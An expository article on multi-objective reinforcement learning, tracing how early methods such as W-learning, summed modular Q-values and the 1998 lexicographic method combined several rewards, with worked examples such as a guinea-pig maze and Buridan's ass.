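# Multi-criteria reinforcement learning: how early methods combined several rewards, and what followed

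## Rewards with several components: the terms and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In the standard form, the reward is a single number. Multi-criteria (or multi-objective) reinforcement learning gives the agent several numbers at each step, one for each of its designers' goals, which often conflict. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, give the example of a water reservoir. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator stores it through winter and spring, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the people who live on its shores.

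Designers commonly deal with such conflicts by combining the rewards into one number. They put a large penalty on a flood, a reward on power output and a penalty on every step with too little irrigation water, then run the learner and adjust the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this tries only a few of the possible combinations, and that it leaves engineers making trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should make. A more mathematical question is whether any single number can replace the separate rewards, and the methods in this field differ mostly in how they answer it.

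### Learning from a single reward

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) described a system whose state at any moment is a set of quantities, and in which someone has to make decisions at certain times. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a version of this that involves chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

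A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, such as left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4.

To judge a policy, one adds up the rewards it brings. Most work discounts later rewards: a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its size, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, since a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from there on. For the best policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

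V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. Anyone who knows all the probabilities can solve this equation with value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side.

A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities. Q-learning, the algorithm on which most of the early multi-criteria methods build, gets round this by keeping a table of Q-values. A Q-value is the long-term reward expected from taking an action in a state and following some policy afterwards; in Q-learning, that policy is the best one. After each step the agent has seen a state s, its own action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and it corrects one entry of the table:

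Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience shifts the old estimate. Take a corridor that leads to a junction, where a left turn ends the run with a reward of 1, and let α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every entry start at 0. On the first run the entry for the left turn rises to 0.5. The entry for walking down the corridor stays at 0, because the junction's entries were all still 0 when the agent updated it. On the second run the corridor's entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the left turn's to 0.75. Over many runs they approach 0.9 and 1. The reward thus affects earlier entries one step at a time, and the agent never needs the transition probabilities. In a finite problem the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually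 lowers α at a suitable rate.

Both formulas contain a "max". With a single reward nobody needs to ask what it means.

### Vectors, and a maze with four outcomes

With several objectives, each step brings a reward vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. Most of the single-reward framework still applies, because we can average vectors, add them and multiply them by γ. Every policy therefore has a value vector, the list of its expected long-term rewards, which Hayes and colleagues define by the same discounted sum as before, with vectors in place of numbers. But one policy may have a higher value than another on one objective and a lower value on a second, so that neither vector is larger. "The best policy" then has no meaning until someone supplies a way to compare vectors. In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari (1998) have two main requirements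 for such a comparison. It should cover any pair of policies, and it should be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. An optimal policy is then one that is at least as good as every other.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, imagine a guinea pig in a maze with four stashes of food. The animal runs to one stash and eats, and the experimenter then puts it back in its cage, so each run brings one meal. The reward vector has two components, hay and carrot.

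| Place | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If we ignore discounting along the corridors, only four deterministic policies matter, one for going to each place. The value vector of each policy is the payoff at the place it goes to.

In a plot of the four places with hay on the horizontal axis and carrot on the vertical axis, place 1 is at the far right of the horizontal axis and place 2 is at the top of the vertical axis. Place 3 lies on the diagonal, well outside the straight line from place 1 to place 2. Place 4 is close to place 3, slightly to the right and rather lower.

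One vector Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy's value vector dominates its own. The Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto set, and their value vectors make up the Pareto front. In the maze, places 2, 3, 4 and 1 have 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 units of hay, and 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 units of carrot. More hay always means less carrot, so no place dominates another and all four policies are Pareto-optimal. A policy that went to a fifth place with [0.5, 0.5] would not be Pareto-optimal, because place 3 has more of both.

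The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, the outline that a rubber band would take if one stretched it round pins at those points. For the maze it is a triangle with corners at places 1, 2 and 3. Place 4 is inside, though only just. On the edge between places 3 and 1, the point with 0.7 hay has 0.45 carrot, and place 4 has 0.4. That gap of 0.05 matters a good deal, because a weighted sum of the components always reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull, and place 4 isn't one. (Many authors use "convex hull" more narrowly, for just those policies that some weighted sum would pick.)

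Barrett and Narayanan write that some other location "dominates" place 4 whatever the weights. Here "dominates" means only that, for each choice of weights, some place scores higher than place 4. It is not the same place for all weights, and no single place beats place 4 on both foods.

A randomised policy dominates place 4, however. An animal that goes to place 3 three times in four and to place 1 otherwise eats, on average, 0.7 hay and 0.45 carrot, which is as much hay as at place 4 and more carrot. Place 4 therefore belongs to the Pareto set if only the four deterministic policies are allowed, but not if randomised policies are allowed too. The Pareto front then consists of the two edges of the triangle that run from place 2 to place 3 and from place 3 to place 1. No single run yields [0.7, 0.45], since the animal eats either at place 3 or at place 1. This may not matter for a guinea pig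 that will make many runs, but Hayes and colleagues point out that medical patients would probably object if someone picked their medicine at random, however good the average.

Researchers have mostly compared vectors in one of four ways:

- A weighted sum multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results, so that with weights of one half each, place 4 scores 0.55 and place 3 scores 0.6.
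- Pareto dominance ranks one vector above another only if it is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, and leaves all other pairs of different vectors unranked.
- A lexicographic order compares the first component and looks at each later one only when all the earlier ones tie, as a dictionary does with letters: [0.6, 0.6] comes above [0.6, 0.2] but below [0.61, 0].
- Limits on some components rule out every policy that fails to meet them, and the agent maximises what remains among the rest.

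A weighted sum is a form of scalarisation, which turns the vector into one number that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. The lexicographic order, the main case in the 1998 paper, also ranks any two different vectors, but without producing a number. Pareto dominance does not meet the first of the two requirements above, so a method that relies on it has to return a set of policies and leave the final choice to somebody.

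### The problem before reinforcement learning

Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and resource decisions, had worked on vector rewards for some thirty years before reinforcement learning researchers took them up. They asked how much of Bellman's method still works when the "max" is redefined for vectors. The method relies on the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from the state now reached. One can therefore work backwards from the end, keeping only the best continuation from each state.

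Mitten (1964), in *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes*, gave sufficient conditions, based on how the returns of the parts combine, for building an optimal process out of optimal subprocesses. Brown and Strauch (1964), in *Dynamic Programming in Multiplicative Lattices*, a RAND memorandum published as a journal article the following year, proved the principle of optimality and the existence of optimal policies for a class of problems whose returns are only partially ordered. These returns form a lattice, an ordered set in which two elements may be incomparable but always have a smallest element above both and a largest below both. Rewards of hay and carrot have this structure. The smallest vector above [1, 0] and [0, 1] is [1, 1], but no place in the maze gives that much, which shows the limits of the idea. Gabor and colleagues describe Brown and Strauch's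 result as apparently the earliest on vector-valued dynamic models, and note that it covered finite horizons, meaning problems with a fixed last step.

A second line of work replaced the numerical objective with a preference relation. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) gave conditions under which the backward recursion still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten had in mind a dialogue between a decision maker and a computer. A year later, Matthew Sobel extended the approach to problems without a last step. Sobel proved that an optimal policy exists exactly when some stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is optimal. Sobel also proved that the usual step-by-step method of improving a policy still leads to better ones. Lexicographic priorities are one case of such a preference relation, and Gabor and colleagues name Mitten and Sobel as predecessors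 of their ordering of criteria.

D. J. White's 1982 paper addressed the case where no complete ranking is given. White made the unknown in the Bellman equation a set of vectors. For each state and time step, the method adds each action's reward vector to every probability-weighted combination of vectors from the sets of the possible next states, pools the results across actions, and discards the dominated vectors. In the maze, which is deterministic, the recursion correctly returns all four payoffs at the entrance. Later papers on multi-objective learning algorithms have cited these equations many times.

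White's recursion does not always give the correct set of Pareto-optimal value vectors. In *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, Mifrani (2023) constructed a process with two states, two actions and four time steps, with no decision at the last step, which gives 64 deterministic policies. A search through all 64 found six Pareto-optimal value vectors. White's recursion produced the same six plus seven that none of the 64 policies attains, such as (30.0, −7.8).

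The error arises because actions can have random outcomes. Suppose an action may lead to state A or state B, and both can later lead to state C. The recursion can combine a continuation from A that turns left in C with one from B that turns right in C. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time cannot do both. This problem doesn't occur with a single reward, because one continuation from C is best however the agent got there. With several rewards there may be many undominated continuations, and the agent would have to remember where it came from to pick the matching one. Mifrani proved that the equations do hold if policies may depend on the history of states, if actions have deterministic outcomes, or if the process has at most three time steps. The recursion therefore solves a slightly different problem from the one White posed, and anyone who builds a learning algorithm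 on it has to decide whether the agent can remember past states.

Henig (1983), in *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming*, showed that under monotonicity conditions that MDPs satisfy, the Pareto-optimal policies include a stationary one, and all Pareto-optimal returns lie in the convex hull of the returns of stationary policies. Henig (1985), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming with Returns in Partially Ordered Sets*, distinguished a maximal return, which no other return dominates, from a greatest return, which is at least as good as every other. The two coincide when returns are single numbers, but the deterministic policies in the maze have four maximal returns and no greatest one. Bellman's principle holds for maximal returns too, but Henig argued that computing them takes significantly more effort. More recently, Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon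 vector-valued Markov decision processes*, turn the search for Pareto-optimal policies into a linear program with a vector objective and give an algorithm that lists all the deterministic Pareto-optimal policies.

The recursions in this tradition start from a known model, in which every transition probability and reward vector is given. Barrett and Narayanan's guinea pig also knows what is where, because it has run the maze before. A learning agent has to visit place 2 to find out that it holds carrot, and in a larger problem it must estimate value vectors from noisy samples while still deciding what to try next. How much it has to store depends on how it compares value vectors. For each state and action, it needs a single number under fixed weights, a single vector under a lexicographic order, and a set of vectors to learn the whole Pareto set.

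## One learner per goal, and a rule for choosing between them

Some of the earliest multi-goal learning methods gave each goal its own learner, with its own reward and table of Q-values. They compared the learners' numbers only when choosing an action, which avoided the need to compare value vectors. A guinea pig built this way would have one learner for hay and another for carrots, and neither learner's table would contain anything about the other food.

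Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, took the idea from robotics. Rodney Brooks had built mobile robots in layers, such as one for avoiding things and another for finding food, but the programmer had to decide when each layer controlled the robot. Humphrys wanted the robot to learn this. At each step, every learner selects the action with the highest Q-value in its table, and a rule picks which of these actions the robot carries out. Every learner then observes the next state and its own reward, and updates its table. Learners whose actions the robot did not take can still learn from the step, because the Q-learning update uses the best next action in the learner's own table, whatever the robot does next. Each table can also leave out parts of the state that don't affect its learner's goal, which keeps it small.

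### The rules, on two small examples

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the choice of rule with two learners and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values of learner 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Q-values of learner 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Learner 1 does slightly better with action 1, and learner 2 does much better with action 2.

**Learned switch.** Long-Ji Lin proposed in 1993 to train one more Q-learner, the switch, to choose among the others. Its actions are the other learners, so its table holds Q(s, i), the long-term overall reward expected from obeying learner i in state s. If the overall reward is the sum of the two learners' rewards, obeying learner 1 brings 1.1 and obeying learner 2 brings 1.9, so the switch learns to choose learner 2. With a different overall reward, it might choose learner 1. Humphrys objected in 1995 that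 designing the overall reward may be as hard as designing one for a single learner that does everything.

Under the **highest Q-value** rule, the robot takes the action with the largest number in any learner's table. Here 1.1 is larger than 0.9, so it takes action 1. Learner 1 gets 1.1 and learner 2 gets nothing.

**W-learning.** The robot obeys the learner that would lose most if it were overruled. Each learner keeps a second table of weights, W_i(s), and after each step every learner except the winner makes the update

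W_i(s) ← (1 − α) · W_i(s) + α · [ Q_i(s, a_i) − ( r_i + γ · max over b of Q_i(s′, b) ) ]

The bracket is the value learner i predicted for its own action a_i, minus what it received when the robot took a different action. Suppose learner 1 starts in control. Learner 2's weight rises towards 0.9 and learner 2 takes over. Learner 1's weight then rises only towards 0.1, so learner 2 keeps control and the robot takes action 2, for a total of 1.9. The weight of the learner in control must not be updated. That learner loses nothing on average, so an update would pull its weight towards zero until it lost control, and control would keep switching between the learners.

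**Negotiated W-learning.** If all the learners have Q-values for the same actions, they can compute these losses at once. The procedure starts with a random leader whose weight is 0 and computes Q_i(s, a_i) − Q_i(s, a_k) for every other learner i, where a_k is the leader's action. If the largest loss exceeds the leader's weight, the learner with that loss becomes the leader, with the loss as its weight, and the comparison repeats. In the example, learner 2 ends up as leader whichever learner starts.

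**Largest sum.** The robot adds the learners' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Here that is action 2, with 1.9 against 1.1 for action 1. Karlsson called this rule "greatest mass" in 1997.

The rules divide differently in the guinea pig's maze. At the entrance, the hay learner's Q-values for places 1 to 4 are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.7, and the carrot learner's are 0, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The hay learner therefore always proposes place 1, and the carrot learner place 2. The learned switch, highest Q-value and both kinds of W-learning choose only among proposed actions, so they send the animal to place 1 or place 2, which tie. Adding the Q-values gives totals of 1, 1, 1.2 and 1.1, so only the sum rule sends the animal to the compromise, place 3.

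In a dissertation with the same title as the 1996 paper, Humphrys (1997) extended the loss rule to cover all actions, not just those the learners propose. The extended rule picks the action for which the largest loss to any learner is smallest. At place 3 each learner in the maze loses 0.4, and everywhere else one of them loses more, so this rule also picks place 3. Doubling the hay reward changes the largest losses at the four places to 1, 2, 0.8 and 0.6, so the animal goes to place 4. With the same doubled reward, the sum rule picks place 1, and no weighted sum picks place 4.

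Humphrys doubted that adding up Q-values was a good idea with many learners. In one example from the dissertation, seven learners face two actions. Action 1 is worth 10 to one learner and 3 to each of the other six, while action 2 is worth 0 to the first learner and 5 to each of the others. The sums are 28 and 30, so the sum rule takes action 2. Under W-learning the robot takes action 1, because the first learner would lose 10 if it didn't get its preferred action, while each of the others would lose only 2. Humphrys argued that a gap as large as 10 against 0 must mean the first learner has an opportunity that won't return soon, because otherwise it could take the opportunity a few steps later and discounting would reduce the value only slightly.

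The dissertation also gives an opposing example, in which four learners each have a favourite action worth 1 to them. Learner 4's favourite is also worth 0.99 each to learners 1 and 2, but nothing to learner 3. The sum rule chooses this action, for a total of 2.98. Negotiated W-learning, started from the same action, switches to learner 3's favourite, which is worth nothing to the other learners. Humphrys expected such cases to be rare because he thought different goals seldom reach a critical point in the same state.

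### The house robot

Humphrys compared most of these rules in a simulated house, where a robot served as security camera, smoke alarm and vacuum cleaner. People crossed the house at random and left dirt, fires broke out and spread, and the entrances and inner walls changed from run to run. The robot scored 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching its charging plug. It lost a point for getting in the family's way, and smaller amounts for every step when a fire was burning or an unseen stranger was in the house. With 1.2 million states and nine actions, a full table would have had 10.8 million entries, so Humphrys used neural networks in place of the larger tables. The discount factor was 0.6.

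| Method | Table entries needed | Best score per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 10,800,000 | 6.285 |
| Hand-written strict hierarchy | none | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each learner seeing part of the state | 1,600 | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 9,601,440 | 13.641 |
| W-learning, weights based on the full state | 9,601,440 | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value | 1,440 | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 1,440 | 18.212 |

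The hierarchy put fires first, then people, then dirt. All the methods with several learners beat it by a wide margin. According to Humphrys, this is because good behaviour in this house interleaves the goals, for instance by picking up dirt on the way to something else.

The ranking among the learning methods is much less certain. For the W-learning variants and the highest-Q rule, Humphrys tuned the sizes of the eight learners' rewards with a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds better candidates from good ones. The search judged candidates by the overall score, so the rewards were tuned to that score even though the learners never received it as a reward. The single Q-learner had no such search, although Humphrys did adjust its networks and training schedule. The learned switch had five learners instead of eight, with every reward fixed at 1 or 0, and its entry count in the table is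 what eight learners would need. The methods also differed in which parts used neural networks, which are less exact than lookup tables. A gap like that between 13.4 and 13.6 is therefore weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

The reward sizes set each learner's influence. Multiplying a learner's rewards by ten does not change which actions it prefers, but makes its Q-values and its losses ten times as large. In the best team for negotiated W-learning, the reward was 1.00 for identifying a person, 0.87 for picking up dirt, 0.34 for putting out a fire and 0.01 for reaching the plug. These numbers work much like weights chosen by a designer, except that a search found them.

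The two-action example suggests that W-learning should beat the highest-Q rule, yet both versions that learned their weights over time scored lower. Humphrys thought that the house contained few such conflicts. When two actions are nearly equal for one learner, they are usually moves in similar directions, so they are nearly equal for the other learner too. W-learning with partial states was also handicapped because the fire learner saw only the direction of the smoke, so it had one weight for "smoke to the west" whether the dirt learner wanted to go west or east. Negotiated W-learning needs no table of weights because it recomputes the losses at every step. It took an average of 2.3 rounds, out of a possible nine.

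Humphrys concluded that the learners' selfishness is justified. The experiment can't support that as a general claim, because Humphrys never ran the sum rule, the obvious cooperative alternative.

### Why separately learned values do not add up

The sum rule has a more basic problem when each learner learns its Q-values independently. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small example. An agent stands between two pieces of food, one step to the left and one step to the right. Eating either gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent may also wait. One learner receives the reward for the left piece and the other receives the reward for the right piece. The discount factor is 0.9.

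| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-food learner | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right-food learner | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Each learner values waiting at 0.9, because after waiting it could still go to its own food and collect 1 a step later. Each value is correct for a learner that will control the agent from then on. But the two learners can't both be in control, and the sum of their values counts both meals. The agent waits, ends up in the same state with the same values, and so keeps waiting forever, with a total reward of 0.

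Waiting scores higher than either meal, so breaking ties at random would not help this agent as it would an ass between two equal bales of hay. The same problem can arise when the meals are unequal. With rewards r₁ and r₂, the agent waits whenever γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). For equal rewards, that means any discount factor above 0.5. The guinea pig would also starve if it were allowed to wait at the entrance of its maze, since waiting would total 1.8 and place 3 only 1.2. Humphrys's extended loss rule also makes the agent wait, because each learner then loses only 0.1, whereas one of them loses 1 if the agent moves to either side. Rules that follow a single learner avoid the problem, because waiting is not the highest-valued action for either learner.

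The sum rule swaps the order of summing and maximizing. The correct value of the next state is the maximum over actions of the summed Q-values. Separate learners instead use the sum of their individual maxima, which is at least as large, and larger whenever no single action is best for all of them.

Laroche and colleagues found the effect in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit position had its own learner. With separately learned values and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. They also proved that no such trap exists if every move can be undone, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1 divided by one less than the number of actions, which is 1/3 for four actions.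 But a low discount factor makes distant fruit worth almost nothing, so a little random noise in the rewards was enough to hide it.

In the late 1990s, Singh and Cohn's *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* had already used the separate values safely, as bounds. It assumes that all transition probabilities are known, that no reward is negative, and that each task has already been solved alone. The sum of the separate optimal values is then an upper bound on what the agent can achieve on all the tasks together. The largest of those values is a lower bound, because the agent can always pursue one task and ignore the rest. Their algorithm starts from these bounds, tightens them by value iteration, and discards an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

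In the waiting example, the value of the starting state has a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 2. The upper bound for waiting begins at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and shrinks by a tenth with each update, to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31 and eventually 0.96 on the seventh update. Going left is worth exactly 1, so the algorithm then drops waiting permanently. The sum rule goes wrong because it treats the initial upper bound as the true value.

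Singh and Cohn tested the merging algorithm on a five-by-five grid where an agent had to find food and avoid a predator. Each task alone had 625 states, and the two together had 15,625. Choosing actions greedily from the separate solutions gave results well below the optimum. The merging algorithm reached the optimum, while solving the joint problem from scratch took four to five times as many updates.

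### Learning under the joint policy

A learning agent without a model can correct the values themselves. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the sum rule but train each learner with Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning whose name lists what it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. The update becomes

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_i(s, a) + α · [ r_i + γ · Q_i(s′, a′) ]

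Here a′ is the action the whole agent takes next, which may not be the one with the highest Q-value for learner i. Summing the bracketed term over all learners gives the total reward plus γ times the summed Q-value of a′. Since the agent chose a′ to maximise that sum, the result is the Bellman equation for the total reward. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent then reaches a globally optimal policy, but that it does not if each learner uses ordinary Q-learning.

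In the waiting example, suppose the tables start with the bad values and α is 1. Each time the agent waits, each learner's value for waiting falls to 0.9 times its old value. After six updates, the sum has fallen from 1.8 to 0.96, and the agent goes for one of the meals. From then on, waiting is worth 0.9 in total, the discounted value of the one meal the agent will eat.

Sprague and Ballard published the same fix in the same year and called it GM-Sarsa (GM stands for "greatest mass"). They argued that policies optimised separately may not perform well once merged, so each learner should learn in the context of the whole task.

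The repair removes some of the design's advantages because predicting a′ requires information about everything that influences the joint choice, including the state of other learners' goals. Laroche and colleagues proved that learning under the joint policy reaches the optimum if every learner observes the full state. A fruit learner that observes only its own fruit can't reliably predict where the agent will go next, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In their tests, the learning converged anyway. It came close to the best play in Pac-Boy with a discount factor of 0.9, though it had trouble with the last few fruits. It also handled noisy rewards better than separately learned values did.

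The learners also stop being independent. A Q-value learned under the joint policy depends on the other learners, so adding or removing a goal makes the old tables wrong. By contrast, Humphrys could add a learner without retraining the others when using the highest-Q rule or negotiated W-learning. If everything works, the agent behaves exactly as a single learner with the summed reward would. In the maze, both go to place 3.

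The sum also requires rewards on comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated rabbit that had one learner for finding food and one for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf learner's reward by ten, as might happen if another programmer had written it, GM-Sarsa settled at a clearly lower score. They cite an earlier proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that with three or more actions no rule can do all of the following: work for any set of learners, adopt an action that all of them prefer, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore the scale of each learner's Q-values, and keep any one learner from always getting its way. The highest-Q rule, the loss rules and the sum all depend on scale. In the two-action example, multiplying learner 2's values by ten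 changes the highest-Q choice from action 1 to action 2.

Simpkins and Isbell returned to a learned switch, with its own reward for living long and eating well. It performed about as well as GM-Sarsa when the rewards were on matching scales, and did not deteriorate when one scale changed. The drawback, which Humphrys had objected to in 1995, is that someone must specify an overall reward that determines how much food is worth a given risk of meeting the wolf.

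### Recent modular systems

Such designs are still used, mostly with neural networks instead of tables. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies a deep version of W-learning to a web server that must balance response time against the cost of changing its configuration. Each objective has one network for its Q-values and another for its W-values.

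Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, replace learned losses with bids. Each goal has its own policy, which outputs an action and a bid, and the highest bidder controls the agent for a fixed number of steps. Policies lose reward for bidding, since otherwise each would learn to bid the maximum. In one version only the winner loses reward, and in the other all bidders do. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, in the first version, control goes to the policy with the most to gain from it, which is close to Humphrys's criterion. The result requires that the policies' bids are in a stable equilibrium without randomised bidding, that the winning policy's gain exceeds the others' by enough, and that the bid limit is high enough.

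In the main test, a robot feeds cats that wander about and leave if they wait too long, and the score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The all-pay auction scored 72.5 and the winner-pays auction 49.4. Deep W-learning scored −10.3, and the best single policy, trained on the total reward, scored −14.2. The auctions also clearly beat both alternatives on the Atari game Assault. On a second game, Air-raid, their lead over the single policy was smaller than the variation in that policy's score between training runs.

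Shabadi and Mallik attribute deep W-learning's poor results to long tasks with many similar goals, in which a policy loses very little by being overruled once. In his dissertation, Humphrys calculates that a learner one step from a reward of 1 loses 1 − γ if it has to wait one extra step. That loss is 0.4 for the house robot, whose discount factor γ is 0.6, but 0.01 when γ is 0.99, a difference that a neural network's errors can easily hide.

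Two other papers from 2026 keep separate policies and use learned components to choose between them. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, specialised modules with a learned switch had the best average result in a test of navigation near a predator, though with only three training runs. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that simulates several steps of each available policy in a learned model of the world and scores the outcomes with a shared value function. This makes the scores comparable, but the system does not have one policy per goal.

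The auction also has a weakness. It may send the robot to a single cat in one corner because that cat is the most urgent, even when feeding all the others in the opposite corner would earn more. Shabadi and Mallik suggest letting groups of policies combine their urgency. For goals of different kinds, they propose a lexicographic order with safety first.

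## The 1998 method: rewards compared in a fixed order of priority

In 1998, Gabor and colleagues had already built a learning method on a lexicographic order, which compares rewards in a fixed order of priority. Their agent is a single learner with a table of vectors, and it uses a lower-priority objective only to break ties. The goals therefore don't compete for control. The scales of the rewards don't matter either, so multiplying every hay reward by ten changes no comparison.

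*LPPG-RL* (2025), a method of the same type, credits the 1998 paper with the first exploration of lexicographic objectives in reinforcement learning. The ordering itself goes back to Mitten and Sobel, and *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) places the 1998 paper in their line of work, known as ordinal dynamic programming. The 1998 paper added a theory that covers more kinds of reward, and rules for an agent that has to learn the values from experience.

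### An ass that guards its food

The main example in the paper is Leibniz's ass, more often called Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two plates of food. In the usual story, it starves because it has no reason to prefer either plate. In the version by Gabor and colleagues, someone may steal one plate while the ass eats from the other. The ass can't bear to lose either, so it stays in the middle to guard both until it dies.

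The problem has 12 states, since the ass is in the middle, at the left plate or at the right plate, and each plate is full or empty. The ass can stay, move left or move right. If it stays at a full plate, it eats the food. If it stays at an empty one, new food may appear. Whenever it is at one plate, the other may change too, but nobody steals food while it is in the middle. At each step the reward vector contains the food eaten (1 or 0) and the plates stolen (1 or 0).

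The ass could maximize a weighted sum of food eaten and plates protected, and Gabor and colleagues do not argue against this. Pareto dominance is another option, but they required a ranking of every pair of policies, which it does not give. Their "watchmen's compromise" is to lose as few plates as possible while staying alive. The ass compares policies first by food, counted only up to the amount it needs to survive (they corrected their treatment of this cap in 2004). If two policies tie on food, it prefers the one with fewer thefts. Suppose it needs 5 units of food and has three policies to choose from. One brings 0 units with no thefts, another brings 5 units with 2 thefts, and the third brings 8 units with 6 thefts. The last two beat the first and tie on food, since both count as 5 units, so the ass chooses the one with 2 thefts.

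Without such ties, the second objective has no influence. In the guinea pig's maze, only place 1 has a full unit of hay, so an animal that puts hay first always goes there, however many carrots the other places hold. An animal that puts carrots first goes to place 2, so neither order leads to the compromise at place 3. Gabor and colleagues recognised that the other objectives matter only if the main one has several best solutions, and they suggest making the rewards coarser to create such ties.

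Discounting makes exact ties even rarer. If Humphrys's house robot put fires first, it could choose the dirtier of two equally short routes to a fire. But a one-step detour would multiply the value of the fire reward by 0.6, so the robot would never take one, however much dirt lay along the way.

Some tasks already have suitable ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, mention the common case of an agent that should first reach a goal and second take as little time as possible. Gabor and colleagues cite Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which they give as defending human beings, then defending oneself, then serving human beings. Asimov himself put obedience before self-protection. A robot with the same rewards would behave differently under the two rankings, since people could order it to destroy itself only under Asimov's.

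### Dynamic programming with any ordered reward

The paper's theory belongs to abstract dynamic programming, which describes a decision problem by one operator. The operator takes an estimate V of each state's value and returns a value for each state-action pair. In an ordinary MDP, it returns r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′), the expression inside the "max" of the Bellman equation.

The doctoral thesis *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (Szepesvari, 1998) shows how to evaluate a plan with this operator alone. One starts from the value of stopping, applies the operator for the last action, then applies it to the result for the action before that, and continues back to the first. The probabilities and rewards never appear separately, because the operator contains both. Different operators describe different problems. For example, an operator that uses the worst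 possible next state instead of the average describes an agent that prepares for the worst case, and one that includes an opponent's best reply describes a board game.

In the 1998 model the values can be vectors. The model has five parts: a set of possible returns with an order on it, the states, the actions, a list of the actions available in each state, and the operator. Take the ass at the left plate, with both plates full, and let it stay and eat. Suppose a thief takes the other plate with probability 0.2, and the current guess for the next state is (3, 1) if the right plate is still full and (2, 1.5) if it is gone. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out the cap, the operator returns

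food: 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2) = 3.52

thefts: 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 1.19

A second operator, T, selects the highest-ranked of these vectors in each state. The Bellman equation is V = T V, as with a single reward, except that "highest" refers to the chosen order.

The main theorem in the paper gives conditions under which this equation means what one would expect:

1. The states and actions are finite in number.
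2. The returns form a vector space with a suitable measure of distance. The order ranks every pair of returns, and every bounded set of returns has a least upper bound.
3. If a sequence of returns never falls and has a limit, the limit is not below the first term.
4. Better values for the next states never make the operator return a worse value for an action.
5. For a fixed policy, the operator is continuous and brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor.
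6. T leaves exactly one set of values unchanged, and repeated application of T leads there from any bounded guess.

Gabor and colleagues draw three conclusions. First, the values that T leaves unchanged are the best that any stationary deterministic policy can achieve, so the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation. Second, a policy is optimal if it picks the highest-ranked action under those values in every state. Third, if following policy B for one step and policy A afterwards beats following A throughout, then following B throughout is at least as good as following A, so policy improvement works.

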